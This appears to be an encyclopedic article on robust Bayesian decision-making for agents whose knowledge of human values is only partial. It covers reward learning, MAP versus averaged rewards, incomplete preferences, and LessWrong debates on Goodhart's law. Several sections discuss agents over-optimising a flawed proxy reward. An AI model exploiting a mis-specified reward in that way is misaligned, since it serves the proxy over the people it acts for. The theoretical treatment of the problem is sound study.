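# Robust Bayes decisions under uncertainty about human values: choosing actions that are acceptable across a class of reward functions

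## Acting for someone whose values are only partly known

Robust Bayes, or robust Bayesian analysis, is a branch of statistics and decision theory for choices whose inputs nobody can state exactly. Ordinary Bayesian decision theory computes the best action from one probability for each uncertain fact and one number for the worth of each outcome. Robust Bayes uses a set of possible numbers for each and looks for actions that are acceptable across the whole set. This is useful when one agent acts for another. A trustee, a household assistant or an AI system often knows only partly what the people it serves want, and an action that suits one reading of their wishes may be a bad mistake on another.

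### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

An agent chooses from a list of available actions. Each action leads to an outcome, which includes everything about the result that matters to the person concerned. The outcome usually depends on facts the agent does not know, and a probability model is a distribution over those facts. For example, a diner can choose a familiar café, where the meal will be decent, or a new restaurant, where it will be either excellent or bad. The diner does not know how good the new kitchen is, and a probability model might set the chance of an excellent meal at 0.5.

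A utility function gives each outcome a number so that better prospects have higher expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. We can set the utility of the bad meal to 0 and that of the excellent meal to 1. If the diner would accept a 0.6 chance of the excellent meal, with the bad one otherwise, as a fair swap for the decent meal, then the decent meal has utility 0.6. The new restaurant has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the diner should go to the café.

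The 0 and the 1 in this example were arbitrary. A scale from 0 to 100 would have given 60 against 50 and led to the same choice, just as the warmer of two days has the higher temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Preferences determine everything about a utility function except its zero point and its unit. The choice of these matters only when an agent has to compare several utility functions.

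In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The person can rank any two gambles; the rankings never run in a circle; no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed; and mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities from preferences as well. According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), a person who satisfies conditions of this kind acts as though they had formed one precise probability assessment and could treat it as an objective fact. An agent that acts for somebody else may fail the first condition, because it cannot rank two gambles on that person's behalf if the ranking depends on a preference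 of which it has no evidence.

### Rewards, policies and reward learning

Many tasks require a sequence of choices. When a robot tidies a house, each action affects the situation, or state, it faces next. In such sequential problems, the utility function is usually based on a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. The utility of the whole sequence is the sum of these numbers over time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each state.

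Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each object it puts away and loses 20 for each plate it breaks. In an afternoon, a fast policy puts away 30 objects and breaks one plate, for a total of 10. A careful policy puts away 18 objects and breaks nothing, so it scores higher, with 18. If the penalty for a plate were 5, the fast policy would score higher, by 25 to 18.

Few owners could readily say how many tidy objects a plate is worth, so reward learning estimates a reward function from human behaviour, comparisons or instructions instead of asking someone to write it down. The main methods assume that people's choices reveal what they prefer, and that a single number per outcome can represent how much they prefer it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption to economics. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person at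 work, assumes that the person comes close to maximising a sum of rewards, and searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, people pick the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward function that scores the preferred answers higher.

People make mistakes, so these methods usually include a model of noisy choice. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses. With two options whose expected utilities differ by 1, and β = 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and the error rate approaches zero as β grows. The learned reward function therefore depends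 on an assumption about human error as well as on the person's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this model is too simple, since people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains.

### Many utility functions, one decision

Even error-free choices can leave much about a person's values unknown. Suppose the owner of the house has seen both policies at work and picks the careful one. If the penalty for losing a plate is p, the fast policy is worth 30 − p and the careful one 18, so we can infer from the choice that p is at least 12. The penalty could still be 15, 50 or 1,000, and watching the owner make the same choice a hundred more times would not narrow the range. Now suppose that, while the owner is out, the robot comes to a cupboard where it could put away 40 objects but would lose one plate. Going ahead is better than leaving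 the cupboard alone if the penalty is below 40 and worse if it is above 40, and the evidence is consistent with both. The robot cannot avoid the decision by waiting, because waiting is also an action with consequences.

An agent in this position has three options. It can settle on a single estimate of the reward function, say a penalty of 20, and act as though that were right. It can give each candidate a probability and maximise the average of their expected utilities. Or it can keep the whole class of candidates, without weights, and look for actions that are acceptable across the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* illustrates this third option, for a set of probabilities, with a committee in which each member holds one complete opinion and the committee as a whole represents what the agent believes. When the agent acts for someone else, each member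 needs two opinions, one about the facts and one about what the person wants.

### The desk example

A small example makes the three courses easy to compare. An assistant has to clear a desk covered in papers before guests arrive, and cannot reach the owner. The assistant can discard all the papers, discard half, put them in a box, or leave them where they are.

The owner cares about a tidy desk and about keeping papers that may turn out to matter. Let t be the tidiness that an action achieves, from 0 to 1, and l the share of the papers that the owner loses by it. Let w be the weight the owner puts on tidiness, which leaves a weight of 1 − w for the papers. If the owner later needs the papers, the utility of the result is w·t − (1−w)·l. If the owner never needs them, their loss costs nothing and the utility is simply w·t. With q as the probability that the owner will need them, the expected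 utility of an action is

q·[w·t − (1−w)·l] + (1−q)·w·t = w·t − (1−w)·q·l.

The assistant knows t and l for each action, but it knows only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and that q lies between 0.1 and 0.6.

Each value of w indexes a utility function, which fully specifies how the owner trades tidiness against papers, and each value of q indexes a probability model for whether the papers will be needed. A pair (w, q) is enough to calculate expected utility, and the class consists of the pairs that the evidence does not rule out.

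Two past choices could be enough to set bounds like those on w. If the owner once accepted losing 30% of a set of papers, all certain to matter, for a gain of 0.7 in tidiness, then 0.7w is at least 0.3(1−w), so w is at least 0.3. If the owner also refused to lose 70% of such papers for a gain of 0.3, then 0.3w is at most 0.7(1−w), so w is at most 0.7. The two choices give no reason to favour any value between these bounds over another. The range for q might come from a rough memory of how often the owner has come back for old papers.

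The table gives the expected utility of each action at the four corners of the class, where w and q each take their lowest or highest value.

| Action | t | l | w = 0.3, q = 0.1 | w = 0.3, q = 0.6 | w = 0.7, q = 0.1 | w = 0.7, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard all | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | −0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Discard half | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.015 | 0.51 | 0.435 |
| Box the papers | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
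| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, with w = 0.3 and q = 0.6, discarding half has a tidiness term of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so its expected utility is 0.015. Expected utility is linear in q when w is fixed and linear in w when q is fixed, so checking the four corners is enough to find each action's highest and lowest values over the whole class. The same is true of the difference in expected utility between any two actions.

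Discarding everything is best at three corners and worst at the fourth, where the owner cares more about the papers and will probably need them. Boxing is best there, and its value does not depend on q because boxing keeps everything. Comparisons down a column are safe because they use one utility function and one probability model. Comparisons between columns with different values of w depend on the convention that the two weights add up to 1, and another choice of unit would change them.

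### Where robust Bayes comes from

The idea of judging a decision against a set of probabilities dates from the early 1950s. The statistician I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992), a lecture from September 1951, generalised Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions and related it to rational behaviour. Good held that a person cannot always judge which of two probabilities is greater, so a probability is in effect an interval, according to an introduction quoted in What I Just Read's notes on *Good Thinking* (2025). Herbert Robbins proposed a decision rule for such cases in 1951. The statistician names a family of plausible priors, meaning probability distributions held before the data come in, and picks the procedure that does best against the least favourable one, according to *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic,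 2022). In the 1980s and 1990s the work grew into a branch of Bayesian statistics, with James Berger as a leading figure. Berger started from the view that nobody can state a prior without error, especially in limited time, according to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014). Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of "the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". On this view, an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and model would lead to roughly the same one.

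Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, calculates how much a prediction can vary across a class of priors. The prediction is for the next result in a series of trials that each succeed or fail, and the class contains every prior whose density lies between half and twice that of a uniform prior. Before any data, the probability of success on the next trial can be as high as 0.67 and, by symmetry, as low as 0.33. After ten successes and ten failures, the limits are 0.56 and 0.44, so the data remove most of the disagreement among the priors. Data cannot always do this. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses robust Bayes because no data can update part of the prior in its problem, and the rule it adopts removes the dependence on that part.

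Most of this literature varies the probabilities, but values can vary too. Rios Insua and Ruggeri, in *Robust Bayesian Analysis*, count the loss function (a utility function with its sign reversed) among the uncertain inputs. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory*, study a class of loss functions for estimating an unknown quantity. The spread between the best estimates under these functions shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so quadrupling the data halves it. However, every function in their class assigns the lowest loss to a correct estimate, whereas no single action is best for every possible owner of the desk. Even if the assistant learned that q is exactly 0.6, an owner with w = 0.3 would still want the papers in a box and an owner with w = 0.7 would still want them gone. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty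 and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) combines imprecise probabilities and imprecise utilities in one calculation to compare ways to manage an invasive species.

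## Using one reward function: the best estimate and the average

An agent can pick the most probable reward function or average over the candidates. Either way, it has an ordinary optimisation problem, for which there are standard algorithms and nearly always a single answer.

### The most probable reward function

Many reward-learning methods pick the most probable reward function, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, whether or not their designers describe them that way. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that five earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning each return the MAP estimate given the demonstrations, under a suitable prior and model of how people choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a single estimate too.

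Acting on a single best estimate of the reward function ignores what the action is worth under the other candidates. Suppose the robot at the cupboard can put away 40 objects but will lose one plate, and it gives a probability of 0.9 to a penalty of 15 points per plate and 0.1 to a penalty of 1,000. Under the more probable penalty, clearing the cupboard is worth 40 − 15 = 25 points, so the robot goes ahead despite a one-in-ten chance of a net loss of 960 points.

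Strong optimisation makes matters worse because it favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are equally good, but each estimated value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest estimate is then the one with the most favourable error, and its estimate is about 1.5 too high on average. With 1,000 actions, the average excess is about 3.2. When the actions differ in true value, the one with the highest estimate is usually better than most, but its estimate still tends to be too high.

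This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several forms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Selecting lucky errors is "regressional" Goodhart. In "extremal" Goodhart, the proxy reward tracks the intended one in familiar situations but diverges from it elsewhere. The two can occur together. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training changes which answers a language model gives, so the learned reward has to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones.

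### The average, and why it is also a single reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole probability distribution over reward functions. They start from a prior, update it on a person's observed choices with a Boltzmann model of error, and look for the policy with the highest expected value under the posterior. In one of their examples, three quite different reward functions, each with the high reward in a different state, explain the same behaviour, so picking any one of them would be arbitrary.

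Evaluating every policy under every candidate sounds laborious, but a short proof makes it unnecessary. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and d(π) for the list of how often policy π can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted if the problem calls for it. Then

V(π, R) = d(π) · R

E[V(π, R)] = d(π) · E[R] = V(π, E[R]).

The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works, not on the reward function, so a policy's expected value equals its value under the mean reward function. The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the best policy for that mean reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the result beyond finite state spaces. Wang and colleagues prove the same result for language models whose users want different things, where the best policy depends only on the users' mean reward for each answer.

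For the robot, the mean penalty is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 113.5. With this penalty, clearing the cupboard has an expected value of 40 − 113.5 = −73.5, so the robot leaves it alone. Averaging makes the robot cautious here because one unlikely candidate assigns a very large penalty.

In the desk example, suppose the assistant spreads its probability evenly over w from 0.3 to 0.7 and, independently, over q from 0.1 to 0.6. The means are 0.5 and 0.35. Discarding everything then has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.325, compared with 0.300 for boxing the papers, 0.2875 for discarding half and 0 for leaving them, so the assistant discards everything. It would do the same for an owner it knew to have w = 0.5 and q = 0.35, because the calculation doesn't take into account how far the candidates disagree.

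*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) places the average at one end of a family of rules. Each rule scores an answer by −β·log E[exp(−r/β)], where r is the uncertain reward and a smaller β gives low rewards more influence. (This β is unrelated to the one that measures a person's reliability.) Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a reward of 1 and two give it 0. As β grows, the score approaches the average, 0.8. The score is 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, and as β shrinks further it approaches the lowest of the ten rewards, 0.

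The reduction to a mean reward holds only if the agent learns nothing more about the reward before it acts. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent to whom a person will reveal the true reward function at some unknown later time. The value of a policy then has two parts: the mean reward the agent collects while it waits, and how well it can serve the various candidates from wherever it stands when the news arrives. An empty restaurant does well to prepare for a range of orders. If the news comes with a fixed probability p at each step, the agent can solve an ordinary problem with the reward

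(1 − p)·E[R(s)] + p·E[V*(s, R)],

where V*(s, R) is the best value attainable from state s under R, and with a somewhat heavier discount on the future. As the expected wait grows without limit, the second part fades and the agent can do no better than maximise the mean reward.

### The case for averaging

Someone who prefers boxing to discarding, discarding to leaving, and leaving to boxing would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original plan and less money. An expected-utility maximiser would not make this series of trades. Because of such arguments, many writers treat expected utility as the default for any competent agent, and Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends it on grounds other than habit and mathematical convenience. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and those of Savage support the same conclusion.

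Defenders of averaging add that uncertainty about values is ordinary uncertainty. The owner's w is a fact about the owner, just as q is a fact about how often old papers turn out to matter. Turner and colleagues model the reward function like any other hidden variable, and their agent observes everything else about the state of the world. An assistant that averages over q but not over w needs a justification for treating them differently.

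The strongest mathematical support for averaging comes from the complete class theorem. Abraham Wald proved the first results of this kind in the 1940s for unknown facts, and the reasoning carries over to unknown rewards. With n candidate reward functions, each policy can be described by a list of n numbers, its value under each candidate. If the agent may choose between policies at random, the attainable lists form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If no other policy dominates a given policy, its list lies on the upper edge of this set, so a flat surface can touch the set there with the whole set on one side. The tilt of that surface gives n weights, none of them negative. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form a prior, and the policy maximises the average value under it.

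Every undominated policy is one that an averaging agent would choose under some prior, and for every other policy, some averaging policy is never worse and sometimes better. The theorem requires finitely many candidate reward functions, permission to randomise, and a set of attainable lists that is bounded above and contains its boundary. With infinitely many candidates, some undominated policies correspond only to the limit of a sequence of priors.

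An assistant that boxes the papers, for whatever reason, therefore acts as though it had averaged over the reward functions using some prior, even if it never states one. For example, the prior could have a mean w of 0.5 and a mean q above 0.40. The theorem does not identify the right prior, since an assistant that discards everything also acts as though it had averaged, but with different weights.

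The axioms are also open to doubt, partly because an assistant may be unable to rank gambles on the owner's behalf. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives another reason. The axioms apply to preferences over arbitrary gambles between outcomes, and some of these gambles make no sense if there is no limit on what people may care about. For example, an owner might care about keeping the papers without having gambled with them, but that outcome cannot be a prize in a gamble.

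### How much rests on the prior

Discarding everything won under the even prior by 0.325 to 0.300. If the mean of w stays at 0.5, the choice flips to boxing once the mean of q passes 0.40. A density that rises linearly from zero at q = 0.1 to its peak at q = 0.6 has a mean of 0.43, which is enough. The choice also flips if the mean of q stays at 0.35 and the mean of w falls below 0.47. A rough memory of how often the owner has come back for old papers is not precise enough to choose between these priors.

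The assumption that w and q are independent was also a guess. If owners who care more about their papers also need them more often, the expected loss rises, and the strongest possible link between the two lowers the expected value of discarding everything to 0.308. The robot's choice is even more sensitive to the probabilities assumed. With penalties of 15 and 1,000, it should clear the cupboard only if the probability of the larger penalty is below about 2.5%, and few people could justify an estimate of 2% over one of 3%.

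The average also depends on the relative scale of the candidates, which preferences do not determine. If every candidate's weight on tidiness is set to 1, discarding everything beats boxing by only 0.609 to 0.600. The analogy between w and q fails here because different values of w, unlike different values of q, do not share a utility scale.

Choi and Kim also object to using the mean reward because its best policy can differ from the demonstrations the agent learned from. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, so the best policy, which the demonstrations follow, is to try to move right in every state. The learner knows the three middle rewards and estimates the other two. Even with a prior centred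 on the truth, the best policy for the mean reward jumps in the leftmost state, whereas the best policy for the MAP estimate matches the demonstrations. In a set of grid problems with the correct prior, policies based on the mean lost between 0.50 and 2.21 in value, while those based on the MAP estimate lost between 0.16 and 0.77.

This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the average over the distribution, while Choi and Kim score policies against one true reward. Under a model of noisy choice, the distribution includes reward functions under which the demonstrator made mistakes. Averaging over them can correct a real mistake, but it can also overrule a demonstrator who made none. The outcome depends on the model of error, which is another part of the prior.

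### Does averaging cure over-optimisation?

From 2018 to 2021, contributors to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, debated whether an agent that averages is safe from Goodhart's law. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that it largely is, provided that the designers include everything they know. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), an agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns. People care about 105 of the variables, but the agent can identify only five of these. If it maximises only those five, it puts 200 units into each and nothing into the rest. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105, and every variable takes the same investment to raise, the known five get about 67 units each and each of the others gets about 0.7. Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables need 40 times the investment, and the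 agent neglects those. Finally, he sets utility equal to the lowest of the 105 values, to reflect the belief that losing any one thing people care about spoils the whole. The agent then invests in all 1,005 variables, provided that enough of them are hard to raise that people almost certainly care about at least one of those.

In Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), a robot crosses a grid littered with objects and loses 1 point per turn. Given a penalty of 100 for running over a baby and no other information, it avoids the baby but smashes the vases. It does better if it is also told that people value about one in six of the unfamiliar objects, at 10 points each. Its best route then takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected loss of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3. Designers may be overconfident in their estimates, so Armstrong proposes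 that the robot learn from how they have revised them. If they have raised their estimate from one in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, it can infer that the true share is higher still.

Wei Dai, another regular contributor, asked how this could work for an error that the designers had never considered. If they assigned a value of exactly 0, with no uncertainty, to some kind of computation that is in fact very bad, nothing in the agent's distribution would give it reason to suspect a mistake. Dai also thought that an agent with permanently blurred goals might waste enormous resources on things people turn out not to value, and that if people could shut it down in time, their safety would come mostly from that ability. Armstrong thought avoiding disaster was worth the waste, especially if extra resources add less and less to what people value.

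Armstrong showed in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) that uncertainty about the true utility does not by itself change what an agent does. If the true utility is the proxy plus an unknown error, and each possible error is as likely as its exact opposite, the errors cancel in the average and, by the mean-reward reduction, the agent still maximises the proxy. Uncertainty changes the agent's behaviour only when the errors do not cancel, for instance when the designers know that the policy that maximises the proxy would serve people worse than some default. A commenter objected that the agent could then find a different extreme policy that this knowledge does not rule out. Armstrong agreed, replying that "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

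Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) is the fullest reply. Demski asks why a mixture of reward functions would be safe to optimise hard if slightly wrong ones are not, since the mixture is itself a slightly wrong reward function. The true function can be outweighed even when it is in the mixture. Suppose it has a weight of 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each. A plan that scores −1 on the true function and 1 on each of the others averages 0.2, and beats a plan that scores 0.1 on all three. Only a weight above one half guarantees the true function any influence. Bayesian methods also tend to offer firm guarantees only when the truth is among the candidates, and a real agent's candidates are far simpler than the world.

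Armstrong answered that designers can define the intended utility by a procedure that the agent carries out, which guarantees that it is among the candidates. Armstrong also argued that the agent is likely to sacrifice only a limited amount of the true utility if that utility drops steeply whenever something important is lost. Another commenter expected the agent to consult people whenever a plausible candidate strongly disapproved of a plan. Demski replied that at some point further questions are no longer worthwhile, and the agent then optimises whatever mixture remains. Demski also mentioned having the agent maximise the product of the candidates' utilities, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of an average, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for reducing one of them to zero.

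In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argued against worst-case rules. Anyone who prefers to maximise the minimum over the candidates should have a reason to expect good results from it, and can build that reason into a better prior, which also allows trade-offs. In Armstrong's example, only one of a trillion trillion variables is vital. An agent that maximises the minimum protects all of them, whatever it must sacrifice. If one is already in a bad state, the agent will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of improving it. A commenter replied with the example of a minefield laid by an opponent to do the most harm. The traveller has to work out the worst placement to know what to expect, and that calculation looks much like the rule Armstrong rejects.

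Armstrong's argument works for designers who can turn all their reasons into a prior, and Armstrong granted that people may be safer using a crude minimum than trying to build an elaborate prior themselves. In *AISC team report* (2023), participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp agree that averaging over an ideal distribution would be optimal but doubt that a real agent could have one. Priors are hard to specify, and exact updating can take too much computation. The actions that look best also tend to lie far from the situations on which the designers have data, so the agent relies most on the prior where there is the least evidence to check it.

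## The robust Bayes model: a class of utilities and a class of probabilities

Robust Bayes needs no single prior. It keeps a set U of utility functions and a set P of probability models, and ranks one action above another only if they all agree. Action a is at least as good as action b if and only if

E_p[u(a)] ≥ E_p[u(b)] for every u in U and every p in P,

where E_p[u(a)] is the expected utility of a when p supplies the probabilities and u the utilities. If a does better under some pairs and b under others, the model leaves the two unranked.

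The desk example has four actions, which give six pairwise comparisons, and the model settles two of them. At all four corners of the class, discarding half the papers and boxing them are each better than leaving them. In the other four comparisons, which action is better depends on the corner. For example, discarding half beats boxing by 0.01 when w = 0.3 and q = 0.1, but loses to it by 0.165 when w = 0.3 and q = 0.6.

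Two unranked actions are not equally good. If discarding everything and boxing were equally good, any small improvement to boxing would make it the better choice. Suppose a neater box raises the tidiness of boxing from 0.60 to 0.61. The expected utility of boxing then rises from 0.18 to 0.183 when w = 0.3 and from 0.42 to 0.427 when w = 0.7. Discarding everything is still better at three corners and worse at the fourth, so the two remain unranked.

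### Giving up completeness

The same model follows from the theory of preference if we remove von Neumann and Morgenstern's first axiom, completeness, which requires a person to be able to compare any two gambles. They had doubts about it themselves, and *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) quotes their remark that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for people who cannot compare two options. Robert Aumann, who gave the first systematic theory without the axiom in 1962, found it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient who must choose between 20 more years of life at 70% quality and 15 more years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 against 13.5, but a patient may doubt that multiplication is the right way to weigh them.

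Ríos Insua (1990), in *On the Foundation of Decision Making under Partial Information*, replaces the complete ranking with a quasi-order, which is transitive and ranks every option at least as good as itself but may leave some pairs of options unranked. If preferences over gambles form a quasi-order and also meet conditions on mixing and continuity, there is a family of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the family. A parallel result derives a family of probability distributions from judgements that one event is at most as likely as another. Together, the two families give the definition above.

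### The axioms and the cone of improvements

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, starts from preferences over acts, in which beliefs and values are not yet separate. An act gives a lottery over consequences for each possible state of the world. Nau assumes finitely many states and consequences, and five axioms:

- Preferences form a quasi-order.
- Mixing two acts with the same third act preserves their order, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
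- If each act in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the acts that the two sequences approach.
- One consequence is at least as good as all the others, and one is at least as bad.
- The best consequence is strictly better than the worst.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a closed, convex set of functions v(s, c) represents them, where v(s, c) is the amount consequence c adds to an act's expected utility if the act yields c in state s. One act is at least as good as another exactly when its total over all states is at least as high under every v in the set.

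The proof treats each preference as a direction of improvement. The mixing axiom implies that a preference between two acts depends only on the difference between them. If a change is an improvement, so is a larger or smaller change in the same direction, and the sum of two improvements is also an improvement. The improvements therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at zero.

In the desk example, we can describe a change by two numbers, the tidiness it adds and the share of important papers it saves. The two past choices that set the bounds on w were accepting (0.7, −0.3) and refusing (0.3, −0.7), so (0.7, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.7) are both improvements. The wedge consists of every change we can make by multiplying these two by nonnegative numbers and adding the results. It contains (0.5, −0.2), which is 0.725 times the first plus 0.025 times the second, so we can infer that the owner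 would welcome that change even though we have never seen them face it. Neither (0.5, −0.4) nor its reverse is in the wedge, so the two past choices do not determine whether the owner would welcome that trade.

Under a utility function with weight w on tidiness, a change is an improvement if w times the tidiness added plus 1 − w times the papers saved is at least zero. These changes fill half of the plane. The half-planes that contain the whole wedge are those with w between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wedge is their intersection. In general, for any change outside a closed convex cone, a flat surface separates it from the cone. The tilt of that surface gives a utility function that is consistent with all the known preferences but under which the change is not an improvement. A change is thus a known improvement only if it is an improvement under every utility function consistent with those preferences.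 With complete preferences, the cone grows to fill half the space, and only one utility function is left.

### Separating beliefs from values

The function v(s, c) combines how likely a state is with how much a consequence is worth in that state. Suppose someone thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 and values a prize twice as much when it rains. They will bet like someone who values the prize equally in any weather and thinks the probability of rain is two thirds. We can split v(s, c) into a probability p(s) times a utility u(c) only if we assume a consequence is worth the same in every state.

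Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann built this assumption into an axiom in 1963. The axiom requires that a person who prefers one lottery to another given some event has the same preference given any other event. When preferences are complete, the axiom yields exactly one pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. Nau shows that the axiom is weaker when preferences are incomplete, because there may be few known preferences to carry from one event to another. It guarantees at least one pair in the representing set, but the set can also contain functions that are neither pairs nor mixtures of pairs. In one of Nau's examples, the axioms imply only that an act's expected utility is at least 0.5, although every pair consistent with the preferences gives a value of at least 0.564. Under a stronger version of the axiom, the pairs alone determine all the preferences.

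The split between probability and utility remains a convention, because we cannot tell from a person's choices whether they think rain is likely or care more about what happens when it rains. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, therefore do not claim that the probability-utility pairs in their representation are the person's real beliefs and values.

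### Free pairing and linked pairs

Nau distinguishes four cases, according to what is imprecise and how the parts fit together.

| What is imprecise | The class | Desk example |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | One utility function with a set of probability models | w = 0.5, q from 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Utilities only | One probability model with a set of utility functions | q = 0.35, w from 0.3 to 0.7 |
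| Both, paired freely | Every utility function with every probability model | The whole rectangle of w and q |
| Both, linked | Only certain pairs | A curve or an irregular region within the rectangle |

Free pairing is natural when information about beliefs and values comes from separate sources, as it does for the desk. It is also easy to handle, since r utility functions and s probability models give rs pairs to check, as *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) notes. In 2006 Nau thought it lacked a compelling basis in axioms. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) supplied axioms for both linked pairs and free pairing in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*.

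Beliefs and values become linked when one observation bears on both. Suppose the owner once faced the same kind of desk and discarded everything instead of boxing it. Then the value of discarding, w − (1−w)·q, was at least the value of boxing, 0.6w, so q was at most 0.4w/(1−w). The owner may have cared little about the papers or thought they would hardly be needed, and we cannot tell which from the choice. If the assistant takes the owner's q as its own, the (w, q) pairs (0.3, 0.17) and (0.6, 0.6) both satisfy this bound. Their midpoint, (0.45, 0.385), does not, because it gives boxing a value of 0.270 and discarding only 0.238. The set of pairs consistent with the owner's choice is therefore not convex.

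### Two advisers and no compromise

Missing midpoints matter most when the class comes from people who disagree. Suppose the assistant has two advisers. Ana thinks the owner puts little weight on tidiness and will probably not need the papers (w = 0.3, q = 0.1). Ben thinks the owner puts a lot of weight on tidiness and will probably need them (w = 0.7, q = 0.6). Both would rather discard half the papers than box them, Ana by 0.19 to 0.18 and Ben by 0.435 to 0.42. An assistant that averages their estimates, with w = 0.5 and q = 0.35, would box the papers, by 0.300 to 0.2875, even though both advisers prefer discarding half.

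Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If two people who maximise expected utility differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree on the order of at least two prizes, then the only probability-utility pairs that respect every strict preference they share are their own two. The result covers all acts that can be constructed from the states, prizes and lotteries. With a short list of actions, a compromise may well exist. For example, the pair (0.7, 0.1) ranks the four desk actions exactly as Ana and Ben do, but the theorem implies that this pair would violate some other preference they share. The theorem also assumes that prizes are worth the same in every state and that discussion has not removed the disagreement.

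Averaging the advisers' expected utilities, instead of their opinions, preserves every shared preference, because an act that both prefer also has the higher average. But the average does not correspond to any single pair of probability and utility. When tidiness is at stake, Ben's view counts for more because he gives tidiness more weight, and the average implies a 0.45 chance that the papers will be needed. When important papers are at stake, Ana's view counts for more, and the implied chance falls to 0.25. No single q fits both cases, so the average does not contain a belief about the papers that is independent of what is at stake.

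The shape of the class therefore affects what an assistant may conclude. An assistant that keeps just the two advisers' pairs can rank discarding half above boxing, but it loses that ranking if it pairs every w from 0.3 to 0.7 with every q from 0.1 to 0.6. The philosopher Isaac Levi defends free pairing, which he calls the "cross product rule". In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) accepts that the result on two advisers conflicts with this rule and is a serious objection, but believes it can be answered. The difficulty disappears when either the probabilities or the utilities are precise, and Seidenfeld and colleagues regard a convex set as justified in that case.

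### Ways to specify a class

The most direct way to specify a class is with bounds and orderings. Bounds on a probability can come from comparing two bets. One pays the owner a prize if the papers turn out to matter, and the other pays the same prize with a known chance r. If the owner clearly prefers the first bet when r is below 0.1, clearly prefers the second when r is above 0.6, and cannot decide in between, then q ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. Karni and Vierø use the width of this interval to measure how incomplete a person's beliefs are. They measure the incompleteness of tastes similarly, by the range of guaranteed payments that a person cannot rank against a given lottery.

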